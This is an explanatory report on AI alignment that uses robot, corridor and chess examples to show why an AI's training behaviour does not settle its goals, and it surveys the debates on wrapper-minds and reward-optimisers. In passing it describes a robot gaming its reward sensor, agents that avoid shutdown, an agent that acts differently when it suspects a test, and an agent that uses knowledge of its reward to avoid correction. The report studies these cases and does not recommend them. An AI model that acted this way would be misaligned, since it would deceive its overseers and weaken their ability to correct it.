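# Wrapper-minds and reward-optimisers: why an AI's behaviour in training does not settle what moves it

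## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment studies how to make artificial systems pursue what their builders intend. Much of its evidence comes from watching a system during training, while its builders can still correct it, and researchers disagree about how much they can conclude from it. Two systems may do the same thing in every training situation for different reasons, and then act differently once the situation changes. The disagreement is about what kinds of motivation a trained system could have, and which kinds training tends to produce.

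Suppose a company trains two cleaning robots in simulated flats. A sensor inside the rubbish bin registers each item that falls past it and gives the robot one point. A cover hides the sensor, so the only way to earn a point is to put rubbish in the bin. By the end of training, both robots clear every flat by the same routes and get the same score. The tidying robot works towards rubbish being in the bin, while the point-seeking robot works towards points and has learned how the sensor works. The company then switches to a bin that differs only in having no cover. The tidying robot keeps cleaning, but the point-seeking robot parks beside the bin and waves its gripper in front of the sensor. Nobody could have predicted from the training logs which robot would do which.

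"Works towards" and "wants" are shorthand here. A robot's network is a large set of numbers, and the robot "wants" points if its network predicts which actions will bring points and selects actions on that basis. People disagree about whether real networks contain anything so tidy.

### How training makes a policy

The robots learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries things and a score shapes what it does next. A standard textbook defines it as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Alex Turner, who wrote a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, quotes and disputes this definition in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

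The map from situations to actions is the policy. In current systems it sits in the weights of a neural network: observations go in, and a probability for each available action comes out. Reward is the number that the training process assigns to behaviour, here one point per item. An episode is one run from start to reset, such as a single littered flat from the moment the robot wakes until time runs out. After an episode, or a batch of them, the training program adjusts the weights so that actions followed by reward become more likely. This adjustment is a gradient update, and its simplest form fits on one line:

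$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ for the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ for a step size. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the direction in which to nudge the weights to make $a$ more probable in $s$. Working algorithms refine this method but keep the same principle. Language models also go through updates of this kind, after first learning to predict text.

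In a toy case, the robot sees a crumpled can and can either pick it up or drive on. Its policy has just two weights, one score per option, both starting at zero, so each option has a probability of 50%. The robot happens to pick up the can and bins it, so $R$ is 1. With a step size of 1, the update raises the score for picking up by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5, which brings the probability of picking up the next can to about 73%. If the robot had driven on, $R$ would have been 0 and the weights would not have changed. Once the probability of picking up has reached 99%, the same reward moves each score by only 0.01. The updates therefore barely change a robot that already does the rewarded thing, whatever its reasons for doing it.

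In the formula, reward only multiplies a change to the weights. The policy need not observe $R$, and the equation does not require the network to represent reward. The textbook phrase "so as to maximize" can therefore describe either the training algorithm, which pushes the weights towards policies that collect more reward, or the trained policy, which may or may not choose its actions for the sake of reward. Using the word "agent" for both the algorithm and the policy it produces has caused a good deal of confusion.

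### In and out of distribution

The training distribution is the range of situations that arise in training and how often each occurs. In reinforcement learning, the policy helps shape this distribution, since a robot that never enters the bathroom gets no practice in bathrooms.

The formal definition of leaving this range comes from supervised learning, where each input $X$ has a right answer $Y$. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) compares the joint distribution of inputs and answers in training, $P^{tr}(X,Y)$, with the one in testing, $P^{te}(X,Y)$. The test data are in-distribution if the two are equal and out-of-distribution if they differ. Taken strictly, this makes nearly everything out-of-distribution, because no customer's flat matches the simulated mix exactly. The term is useful only if we also specify which feature differs and by how much.

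*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. Brightness and contrast differ greatly from the training pictures, but features such as the shapes of cars and kerbs barely change. This is a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. The uncovered bin is also a covariate shift, because rubbish still belongs in it. If the family instead began to leave children's drawings on the floor to dry, and the robot had learned in training to bin loose paper, the same sight would call for a different action, which would make it a concept shift.

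For questions about motivation, a situation is "out-of-distribution" in the relevant sense if it differs from training in a way that affects behaviour. Which differences do so depends on the agent. Painting every wall blue would shift the distribution, but both robots would act as before. Removing one small cover would make them act differently from each other.

One way to measure how much new data differs from training data is by distance. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) treats new data as "far" when it lies more than some fixed distance from everything that training could have produced. But the result depends on the choice of measure, and the obvious measures can mislead. For example, an image of a bin without its cover is very close, pixel by pixel, to an image of a bin with one.

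Another approach counts how much more often a situation turns up after training than during it. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses a worst-case ratio between a training distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and a test distribution $\mathcal{D}'$:

$$\rho_{\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}'}(\epsilon) = \inf_{E:\, \Pr_{\mathcal{D}'}[E] \ge \epsilon} \frac{\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}[E]}{\Pr_{\mathcal{D}'}[E]}$$

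$\rho(\epsilon)$ is the smallest ratio of training probability to testing probability among all events $E$ that happen at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time in testing. Suppose the cover was missing in one training episode in 1,000 and is missing in one customer's flat in five, with everything else alike. A fault that spoils a tenth of customers' flats could occur only where the bin is uncovered, so $\rho(0.1)$ is 0.001 divided by 0.2, or 0.005. Such a fault must then have had a probability of at least 0.005 × 0.1 in training, which is one episode in 2,000. In a run of 10,000 episodes it would have appeared at least five times on average, and someone might have noticed it.

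If the cover was never missing in training, the ratio is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* notes that in most of the cases people care about, the test distribution may contain points that never appeared in training. This matters for the two robots because, if their logs agree over a very long run, the situations in which they would act differently were almost certainly rare in training or missing from it.

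Learned behaviour can carry over to new situations, as when robots clean flats they have never seen. But *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that no model can cope with a test distribution that has nothing in common with its training data. A claim that a system "generalises" is therefore incomplete without the type and degree of change.

### How an agent decides, and what it is after

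The two robots have different goals. Agents can also differ in how their decision-making is organised, and these two kinds of difference are easy to confuse.

Two robots can both care about rubbish being in the bin but differ in how that concern guides their actions. The first ranks every action it considers by a single fixed goal, which is to bin as much rubbish as possible. The second feels a pull to collect rubbish when it sees some and to go to the charger when its battery is low, and otherwise it idles. Every flat they trained in contained litter, which both robots handle in the same way. In a spotless flat, the second robot idles, but the first can still pursue its goal by shredding the newspaper and binning the pieces.

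How an agent's goals are organised and steer its decisions is its motivational structure. What the goals are about is its goal content. "Wrapper-mind" is a term about structure, for an agent whose abilities all serve one top-level goal that nothing inside the agent can revise. "Reward-optimiser" is a term about content, for an agent that wants reward itself and chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. An agent can therefore be both, either or neither:

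| | One fixed top-level goal | Several motives, each active in some situations |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at reward | Both: every plan serves the points total, including plans to protect the sensor from repair | Reward-optimiser only: chases points whenever a bin is near, and otherwise avoids stairs and keeps its battery full |
| Aimed at something else | Wrapper-mind only: every plan serves the amount of rubbish in bins | Neither: collects litter on sight, recharges when low, idles in a clean flat |

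All four robots could have the same training record. For the robots in the lower row, rubbish in the bin is a proxy, something that went along with reward in training but might not elsewhere.

The distinction between columns and rows matters because people often mistake an argument about one for an argument about the other. Even if training favours agents that care about reward, such an agent might pursue reward at all times or only near a bin. A proof that capable agents end up with one fixed goal would also leave open which goal that is. The table is a simplification, since a policy can be a set of reflexes with no explicit goal, and many real systems may lie between the two columns.

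### Where the debate began

The term "wrapper-mind" comes from *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022), posted on 17 June on LessWrong, a forum where much early thinking about alignment appeared. In a post earlier that month, the same pseudonymous writer had asked why so many people took for granted that an advanced AI would have a single, permanently fixed goal when humans do not. *Wrapper-minds are the enemy* argued that agents with such a goal are the ones to fear.

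In the comments, Vladimir Nesov, another regular on the forum, said the disagreement was about something else. Nesov allowed that an AI might start out without the wrapper structure, but thought it might still become an agent that has it, or build one. Turner also commented, welcoming the post as distinct from but complementary to points Turner had been making since the spring.

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* was about the content of an AI's goals. It argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained agent will probably not care about reward above all else. So within a single year, critics had challenged common pictures of both how an advanced AI would be organised and what it would pursue.

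Thane Ruthenis then wrote a defence of wrapper-minds, arguing that training in sufficiently varied environments pushes an agent towards a single goal, and that this goal will be close to whatever the training rewards. In the first reply (collected in *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies*), cfoster0 separated the claim about structure from the claim about content by asking two questions about any training process. The first is whether the resulting agent's motivational structure will be one fixed goal on top, mere reflexes, several competing control loops, or a hierarchy of subagents. The second is whether the agent will be motivated towards what training selected for, something that merely correlated with it, or many such things at once.

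Ruthenis answered that an agent with a goal other than the rewarded one would reveal that goal only in situations that training had not covered, and that more varied training leaves fewer such situations. cfoster0 did not think more varied training could close this gap in coverage, because the space of possible situations is practically unbounded and, at any point in training, the agent has had feedback on only a tiny part of it.

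In the same comment, cfoster0 explained the reason for insisting on structure. An agent's behaviour in new situations depends on how its motivation is built. Its behaviour in training does not fully determine what it will do elsewhere, because agents that act the same way in training can act in many different ways outside the training distribution. Predicting what an agent will do there requires a further premise, either about its structure or about the inductive biases of the learning process, meaning its tendency to find some of the solutions that fit the training data rather than others.

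The argument relies mostly on structure, which is perhaps too narrow. If the tidying robot and the point-seeking robot had the same structure, with one fixed goal each, they would still behave differently at the uncovered bin. The content of their goals matters as much there as structure does in the spotless flat.

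## Why identical training behaviour leaves other behaviour open

A training record lists the situations a system met and what it did in each. It puts no logical limit on what the system does in any other situation. Suppose a policy picks one action in every situation, and call the situations in the record $S_{train}$ and the rest $S_{new}$. Two policies can match on all of $S_{train}$ and differ anywhere in $S_{new}$. If every new situation offers $|A|$ actions, then $|A|^{|S_{new}|}$ policies fit the record perfectly.

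If five situations are untested and each allows two actions, $2^5 = 32$ policies fit the training behaviour. A million more episodes in the situations already covered would rule out none of them. Training in one of the five untested situations would cut the number to 16, but it would not settle which action the AI takes in the other four.

We have no reason so far to think the 32 possibilities are equally likely. Most would look arbitrary to an engineer, because they switch between the two actions for no visible reason. A single goal would link the five situations, because an agent pursuing it would act on it in all of them. But even in very simple cases, more than one sensible goal can fit a long training record.

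### Three goals in a corridor

Suppose a robot is trained in a corridor of nine cells with a wall at each end. It starts every episode in cell 6. A coin always lies in cell 9, at the right-hand end, and the robot earns a point for reaching it. After training, the robot walks three steps to the right every time.

It might be doing so to get the coin, to go right, or to reach the nearest wall. All three goals call for the same steps and earn the same points, so the reward cannot favour one over another. They come apart once someone moves the coin or the starting point:

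| Goal | Start in cell 6, coin in cell 4 | Start in cell 2, coin in cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Left | Right |
| Go right | Right | Right |
| Reach the nearest wall | Right | Left |

These two tests can tell the three goals apart only because somebody had already thought of all three. Another robot might go for coins that lie against a wall and otherwise walk right. It would match the "go right" robot in both tests and behave differently only if there were a coin in cell 1.

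Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use the term "training-compatible goal set" for the goals consistent with an agent's behaviour in training. They represent a goal as a reward vector, which assigns a number to each state of the environment. A vector belongs to the set if, in every state visited during training, the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward according to that vector. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was at the far end of every training level. The set for CoinRun includes reward vectors for reaching the coin and others for reaching the end of the level.

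The definition requires a vector to be consistent with the agent's actions only in visited states. In Krakovna and Kramar's setting, we can therefore swap the vector's values for unvisited states and it will still be in the set. They use this to prove a result about shutdown.

In their setting, an agent reaches a state that training never covered. One action shuts it down permanently and gives the shutdown state's reward once. Other actions lead to states it can revisit. Suppose a goal gives 5 to shutdown and 1 to each visit to a revisitable state, and the agent's expected visits there are equivalent to three after discounting. Shutting down is worth 5 and carrying on is worth 3, so the agent shuts down. If the goal instead gives 1 to shutdown and 5 to each visit, shutting down is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 15, so the agent carries on.

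A swap in the other direction often leaves the agent's choice unchanged. If shutdown is worth 3 and the revisitable state is worth 4, carrying on beats shutdown by 12 to 3, and after the swap it still wins by 9 to 4. The proof relies on this asymmetry. If $n$ revisitable states allow such a swap, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ partners in the set that favour avoiding it, and no two goals share a partner. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals then lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% if $n$ is nine.

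To turn this count into a forecast, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks the goal at random from the compatible set. They list both as simplifications. The random draw matters most, because a training process that strongly favoured some compatible goals could make shutdown-avoiding ones far more or far less likely than 90%. The theorem also requires nonnegative rewards, so it excludes agents that dislike some of the states ahead and might therefore have a reason to shut down. The proof covers only cases where the agent cannot get back from the new state to any state it met in training.

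### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Researchers met the same difficulty much earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer from an agent's behaviour which reward function it is maximising. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Ng and Russell found that this set is large, a problem they called degeneracy.

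Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the central theorem. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for rewards $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $R$ lists a reward for each state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, shrinks later rewards. $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ give the probabilities of each next state under the policy's own action and under action $a$. The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the total discounted reward the agent collects from each state by following its policy. The inequality means that the agent could not do better in any state by swapping its usual action for another.

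Cut the corridor down to three cells, set $\gamma$ to 0.9, and watch a robot that always heads right and stays at the right-hand wall once it gets there. The theorem then reduces to two conditions on the rewards for being in each cell:

$$R_3 \ge R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_1 \le 0.1\,R_2 + 0.9\,R_3$$

The rewards (0, 0.5, 1) satisfy both conditions, and so do (0.8, 0, 1). The second robot gets a high reward in cell 1, but the reward in cell 3 is enough higher to make the walk worthwhile. An observer who saw every step either robot could take in the open corridor could not tell them apart. But if somebody puts a barrier between cells 2 and 3 while the robot is in cell 2, the robot with rewards (0, 0.5, 1) stays where it is, and the one with (0.8, 0, 1) turns back to cell 1.

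The rewards (0, 0, 0) also pass, because a robot that gains nothing anywhere has no reason to prefer any route. Amin and Singh point out that no experiment can rule out a constant reward. They call this problem, together with differences of scale, representational unidentifiability. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment. They call the difference between the two robots at the barrier experimental unidentifiability, which a further experiment can remove.

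### Ambiguities that stay harmless and ambiguities that do not

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether it matters that several reward functions fit the data. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all of those functions give the same result for that purpose. An observer who only wants an optimal policy for the environment in which the agent was watched can ignore the difference between (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.8, 0, 1), but the difference matters to one who wants to know what happens after the barrier goes up.

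Some ambiguities remain harmless in any environment. The best-known example besides scaling is potential shaping, which adds a bonus or a charge to every move. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state, with zero for states that end the episode, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ as follows:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

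In the three-cell corridor, let $\Phi$ be 0 in cell 1 and 5 in cell 2, with $\gamma$ still at 0.9. Stepping from cell 1 to cell 2 earns a bonus of 4.5. Stepping back brings a penalty of 5, which is worth 4.5 after one step's discount, so the round trip gains nothing. Over any endless route, the bonuses and penalties cancel in the same way and leave a total of $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent cannot change its starting state, so the bonuses and penalties do not change its best actions, whatever doors or barriers somebody adds to the corridor.

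Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves optimal policies. They also proved that any other transformation, apart from a change of scale, may fail to preserve them unless one assumes more about the environment. For example, if the robot got a flat bonus of 4.5 for every step to the right and no penalty for stepping back, it might move back and forth between two cells for ever.

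Skalse and colleagues describe another ambiguity that is harmless in a fixed environment but can become serious when the environment changes. Suppose the corridor has a slippery floor, so an attempt to step right succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. One robot values the attempt at 1 whatever happens. Another values success at 2 and slipping at 0, and a third values slipping at 2 and success at 0. All three expect 1 from the attempt, so they make the same choices. If the floor is dried and every step succeeds, the attempt is worth 1 to the first robot, 2 to the second and 0 to the third.

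Their theorem generalises this. Let $\tau_1$ describe how actions lead to new states in the old environment and $\tau_2$ how they do so in the new one. Whatever values we choose for the actions whose consequences differ between the two, some reward function gives exactly those values under $\tau_2$ while having the same expected rewards as the true one under $\tau_1$, and so the same optimal behaviour. If enough actions have changed consequences, the old behaviour therefore guarantees nothing about what the agent will find rewarding in the new environment.

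This strong result requires rewards that depend on where an action leads. If rewards depend only on the current state and the action, the slippery-floor ambiguity disappears. Other ambiguities remain, including the one in the barrier example, where each reward is attached to a single cell.

### Goals, mistakes and beliefs

So far, the observer has assumed that the agent acts optimally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent, a human in this case, as a pair $(p, R)$, in which a planner $p$ turns a reward function $R$ into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The paper shows that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

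A robot that walks to the coin may like coins and plan well, or it may dislike coins and plan so badly that it always picks the worst action by its own standards. If a planner $p$ with reward function $R$ produces a policy, then $(-p, -R)$ produces the same policy, where $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle whether the robot loves or hates coins. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Flipping two signs adds very little to a program, so the coin-hating robot is about as simple as the coin-loving one. The simplest explanations also include some that nobody would accept, such as a reward of zero paired with a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs the observed policy.

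They conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than these, because it has to specify many biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. By contrast, a sensible account of a corridor robot might be as short as any of its rivals, but the sign-flipped version would be just as short.

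This problem differs from that of the moved coin because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the agent's complete policy, which leaves no behaviour to predict. The coin-lover and its sign-flipped twin, the coin-hater, would both walk to the coin wherever it lay. If further training removed their planning mistakes, the coin-lover would keep collecting coins but the coin-hater would start to avoid them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and cannot get these from observation alone.

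Knowing an agent's goal would still not be enough to predict its behaviour, because an agent also acts on its beliefs about how the world works. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to make as many patients healthy as possible. It has correctly learned the effects of both treatments. If we add numbers to the example, so that treatment A makes 60% of patients healthy and treatment B makes 40% healthy, the AI picks A.

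The hospital then admits patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues build two models of the disease that agree on every probability the AI could have observed in training. In one model, A would help 80% of the new patients and B 20%, while in the other, A would help 40% and B 80%. The AI's record fits both models, so nobody can tell from it which treatment the AI will choose.

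Bellot and colleagues also show when past behaviour does help predict what an agent will do. If the agent is competent and its goal is known, its past behaviour can sometimes rule out some actions in a new environment. This is easier when the new condition was already common in training, and success in several training environments narrows the possibilities further. If the agent knows that something has changed but nobody has specified how, past behaviour cannot rule out any action.

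The same is true if the agent pursues an unknown proxy, unless we assume some link between the proxy and the measured goal. Suppose that, of the patients the official measure counts as healthy, the AI's own measure also counts at least 90% as healthy. This assumption narrows the preferences the AI could have between the two treatments, but in this example the AI could still prefer either one.

### Is this only the problem of induction?

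A sceptic may object that all of this applies to any prediction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point with the invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald first examined after that date would have to be blue to be grue, and nobody expects that. Every record made so far also fits a robot that fetches coins until 2040 and then throws them away, but no engineer plans for one. Neural networks also often do well on things they have never seen.

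The objection is right that no particular bad policy becomes likely just because many policies fit a record, and the argument from 32 policies gives no reason for alarm on its own. But successful prediction relies on something besides data. For emeralds, it is a preference for "green" over "grue", and for a neural network, it is the inductive bias of the learning process. Skalse and colleagues similarly write that if a new environment lets an agent reach very different states, the reward function that an algorithm has learned will mostly depend on the algorithm's inductive bias.

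"Networks generalise well" is therefore a claim about inductive bias, and the evidence for it comes from the kinds of change that people have tried. It also conflates staying skilled in new situations with pursuing the intended goal there. A robot whose goal is to go right may navigate a new corridor as skilfully as one whose goal is to reach the coin, so its skill is no evidence of which goal it has.

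Goodman's example is easier than most cases in AI because "grue" is obviously contrived, whereas "get the coin" and "go right" are both natural goals. A preference for simplicity might even favour "go right", since a robot can do that without being able to recognise a coin.

### Bringing every situation into training

If the problem is that training leaves out some situations, one solution is to include them all. Ruthenis came close to proposing this in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (2022) and the discussion below it. Each new training scenario rules out some of the proxies that fit the earlier ones. Ruthenis argued that with complete variety and no remaining errors, training would single out the rewarded goal and produce an agent that always pursues it. Real training only approximates these conditions.

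Testing every arrangement works in the nine-cell corridor. There are only 72 ways to put a robot and a coin in different cells, and if the robot walked to the coin in all 72, we would have little reason to worry about its behaviour, at least in that corridor.

Amin and Singh's work suggests that an observer might not need to see every situation. They prove that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead from state to state, on a fixed list of states and actions, can recover an agent's reward function as fully as is possible in theory. The number of environments needed is small and grows only logarithmically. But the proof assumes that the agent acts optimally in every experiment for the same reward function over the same states, and the agent's motivational structure is what is in dispute. An agent with several motives that depend on context, or one that behaves differently when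 it suspects a test, might not meet this assumption.

cfoster0 also doubted that identifying the rewarded goal would make an agent adopt it. Extra scenarios might only improve the agent's knowledge of what its trainers reward. It could know the exact code of the reward function and still want something else, and use the knowledge to avoid further correction.

One of cfoster0's three replies to the proposal itself was that it avoids the central difficulty of generalisation, which is how a system behaves in situations it wasn't trained on. The proposal assumes there are no such situations. This is a fair complaint about the argument, though it would matter little to an engineer who really could train a system on every situation.

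Nobody can train a robot in every situation it might meet. Even a household with 30 features that are each either present or absent has more than a billion possible arrangements, and 10,000 training episodes would cover at most about one in 100,000 of them. Trainers could skip the differences that do not affect what the robot does, but to know which those are, they would need to know what the robot is after, which is what they are trying to find out.

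The remaining reply concerned a more modest version of the plan, in which training covers only the situations that will actually arise. The designers would have to foresee those situations, which depend partly on the AI's own actions. cfoster0 described this as pitting the designers' cleverness against the AI's, something to avoid if at all possible. The danger is slight for a robot in a corridor but grows with an agent's ability to choose where it goes next, so the plan is least dependable for the most capable systems.

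## Wrapper-minds: agents ruled by one fixed goal

If an observer knew that an agent served one unchanging goal, and knew what that goal was, the gaps in the agent's training record would matter much less, because the observer could work out which action best served the goal in each new situation. *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (nostalgebraist, 2022), the first of two posts on the subject, sets out the conditions that such an agent has to meet.

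Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and also plays superb chess. To be a wrapper-mind, it must want paperclips for their own sake and everything else as a means to them. The goal must be a fixed part of its structure, so that the AI's internal processes will never change it without outside interference. The outermost loop of its thinking, which repeatedly decides what to do next, must be a search for whatever produces the most paperclips. This loop chooses which abilities to use and when, so the AI might enter a chess tournament to win money for wire.

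When the AI plays chess, a routine that aims at checkmate takes over. The AI plays well because of this routine, since a desire for paperclips includes no knowledge of openings. The last condition is that control runs only downwards, from the loop to the routine. The routine can report that the game is lost, and the loop can change its plans in response, but nothing the routine finds out can change the loop's goal.

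Since an agent uses its abilities for all its skilled work, nostalgebraist wondered why it also had to have an outer layer with a fixed goal. To nostalgebraist, human planning and reasoning looked more like general tools that can serve different goals at different times. Defining the layer doesn't settle whether training tends to add it.

### What has to be fixed

A wrapper-mind's goal need not be simple, though the paperclip example can suggest otherwise. The goal could have thousands of weighted clauses about things as different as art, friendship and drains, and the agent would still be a wrapper-mind if nothing inside it could revise a clause. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in a comment on nostalgebraist's second post, compared wrapper-minds to people with tyrannical souls in Plato's *Republic*. In such a mind, as in a city under a tyrant, one desire or a small group of desires rules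 and everything else obeys. Kokotajlo thought Plato would have put more weight on there being a single ruler. With wrapper-minds, the emphasis is on the ruling goal being immutable, and especially on the fact that argument and learning cannot change it.

Consistency doesn't make a wrapper-mind either. An expected-utility maximiser gives each outcome $o$ a number $U(o)$ and picks the action $a$ with the highest average, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

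$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

But the formula describes only one choice. Suppose an agent values chess trophies above everything in May, takes up gardening, and by July values roses more, for their own sake. It can maximise expected utility perfectly in both months, with a different $U$ in each. It isn't a wrapper-mind, because taking up gardening changed what it valued most. In a footnote, *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* makes the same distinction and says its argument depends on whether an AI's preferences must be fixed, not on whether they must be consistent.

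Calling an agent a utility maximiser can also tell us almost nothing about it. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that any behaviour can be described as maximising some expected utility. A robot that drives in circles all day maximises a $U$ that gives 1 to driving in circles and 0 to everything else. The essay still predicts that an agent that explicitly represents its utility function will usually be goal-driven, because such a function has to be fairly simple.

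This is a problem for a caveat in nostalgebraist's definition, under which an AI also counts if it merely behaves as though its outermost loop were aimed at the goal. By that standard, the circling robot and every reader of this report would qualify. The definition is more useful if it describes a mechanism in which the agent stores a goal, its choices depend on that goal, and the goal doesn't depend on anything the agent learns.

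A mesa-optimiser is a learned system that runs a search for some objective. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* defines search as evaluating candidates and returning the best. A route-finding algorithm searches in this sense, but a thermostat doesn't. A network could learn to search for checkmates in one part of itself while reflexes ran the rest. Such a network would contain a search but have no wrapper. Programmers could also write the outer search by hand, which would give the system a wrapper it didn't learn. People confuse mesa-optimisers with wrapper-minds partly because they often assume that a mesa-optimiser pursues a single objective at all times, an assumption the alignment researcher Quintin Pope complained about in a reply to nostalgebraist's first post.

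Reasoning from means to ends is even more common. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped much early thinking about alignment, gave the example of someone who makes a chess move to win a game, wins the game to win a tournament, and uses the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. Most people can reason like this, but they do it for different ends at different times, and they don't apply it to the whole world at once for the sake of one end.

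### AlphaZero with and without its search

AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without examples of human play, comes close to having a removable wrapper. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes how its parts fit together. A neural network outputs a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value, which estimates how the game will turn out. A tree search uses the network to explore promising continuations along with some neglected ones. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search passes that value back up the line of moves that led there. In training, the policy learns to predict which moves the search spent most time on, and the value is trained on the results of finished games.

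The search is an outer loop that programmers wrote, and it uses the network's abilities to pursue a single goal. Nothing the network learns can change what counts as checkmate. The full program therefore fits the definition of a wrapper-mind, and it is harmless mainly because it can act only within a chess game. nostalgebraist counted it among the rare machine-learning systems that have a wrapper. The network also plays well without the search, which nostalgebraist took as further evidence that wrappers aren't inevitable.

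Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how good that play is. They ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an engine that builds on AlphaZero's design, with 400 search simulations and with none:

| | Policy alone | Value alone | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, tournament rating | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
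| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela, tournament rating | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

By the usual rating formula, AlphaZero's policy without search would take about 2% of the points in a match against the full program. Newer networks need search less. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes several that play at up to human master strength with almost no search during the game.

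All of these networks learned from a searcher, though. AlphaZero's policy imitates its own tree search. Ruoss and colleagues trained their networks on evaluations from Stockfish, an engine that searches. Even the network in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, which learns from games it plays without search, had first been trained to imitate a search. These results show that a network can keep much of the skill after the wrapper is removed, but they are weaker evidence that the skill could have arisen without a wrapper.

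It is also hard to be sure that the wrapper is gone. A player that uses only the value network still rates the position after each legal move and picks the best move, which is a very shallow search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports signs that Leela's network looks ahead internally, without a tree search around it. That might make the network a limited mesa-optimiser, but it wouldn't show that a fixed goal governs the network's other abilities, since the network only plays chess.

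### People, paperclips and prompts

Human beings were nostalgebraist's main example of minds without a wrapper. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the physics of spin glasses at thirty. The eight-year-old doesn't need to understand any of this for it to happen.

The story can also be told with a goal that never changes. In what Nesov called the standard position, the shifting desires are part of one very complicated goal, which people would discover if they reflected long enough. Another commenter on nostalgebraist's post, quetzal_rainbow, suggested that many human values amount to "what a better version of me would do", so a person's beliefs change while the value stays the same.

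A better test is how someone responds when they expect their values to change. Some people have children partly because they want parenthood to change what they care about. A wrapper-mind would accept new values only if they served the old ones. Bodily needs are a harder case, since nobody is likely to talk a person out of eating or keeping warm, but people have starved themselves to death for a cause. In the discussion of *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, even Ruthenis agreed that humans aren't wrapper-minds, but added that they can act like them and sometimes find it useful.

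Darcey, also commenting on nostalgebraist's second post, asked about a paperclip-maker that has no built-in definition of a paperclip and has to learn from people what the word means. It might find out that people use paperclips to hold sheets of paper together, and conclude that people and paper must go on existing. It would make bigger clips if people began to clip thicker stacks, and would switch to making something else if people began to call that a paperclip.

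Stuart Russell and others have proposed AIs that treat human wishes in a similar way. Roger Dearnaley, replying to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, imagined one that is about 95% sure that fetching a coffee is worth +1, but sees a 5% chance that it has misunderstood people so badly that the act is worth $-10^{25}$. The expected value of fetching it is about $-5 \times 10^{23}$, so the AI does not fetch the coffee and looks for a safe way to learn more.

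Both agents strictly meet the definition of a wrapper-mind. Their idea of what to produce keeps changing, but the instruction to produce whatever people mean, or want, stays the same. If someone convinced Darcey's machine that paperclips were a waste of a planet, it would still make them. But neither agent fits nostalgebraist's picture of a goal fixed in the terms the agent started with, so the definition covers more agents than the rhetoric around it suggests. The second agent, at least, might be much safer than the usual paperclip-maker.

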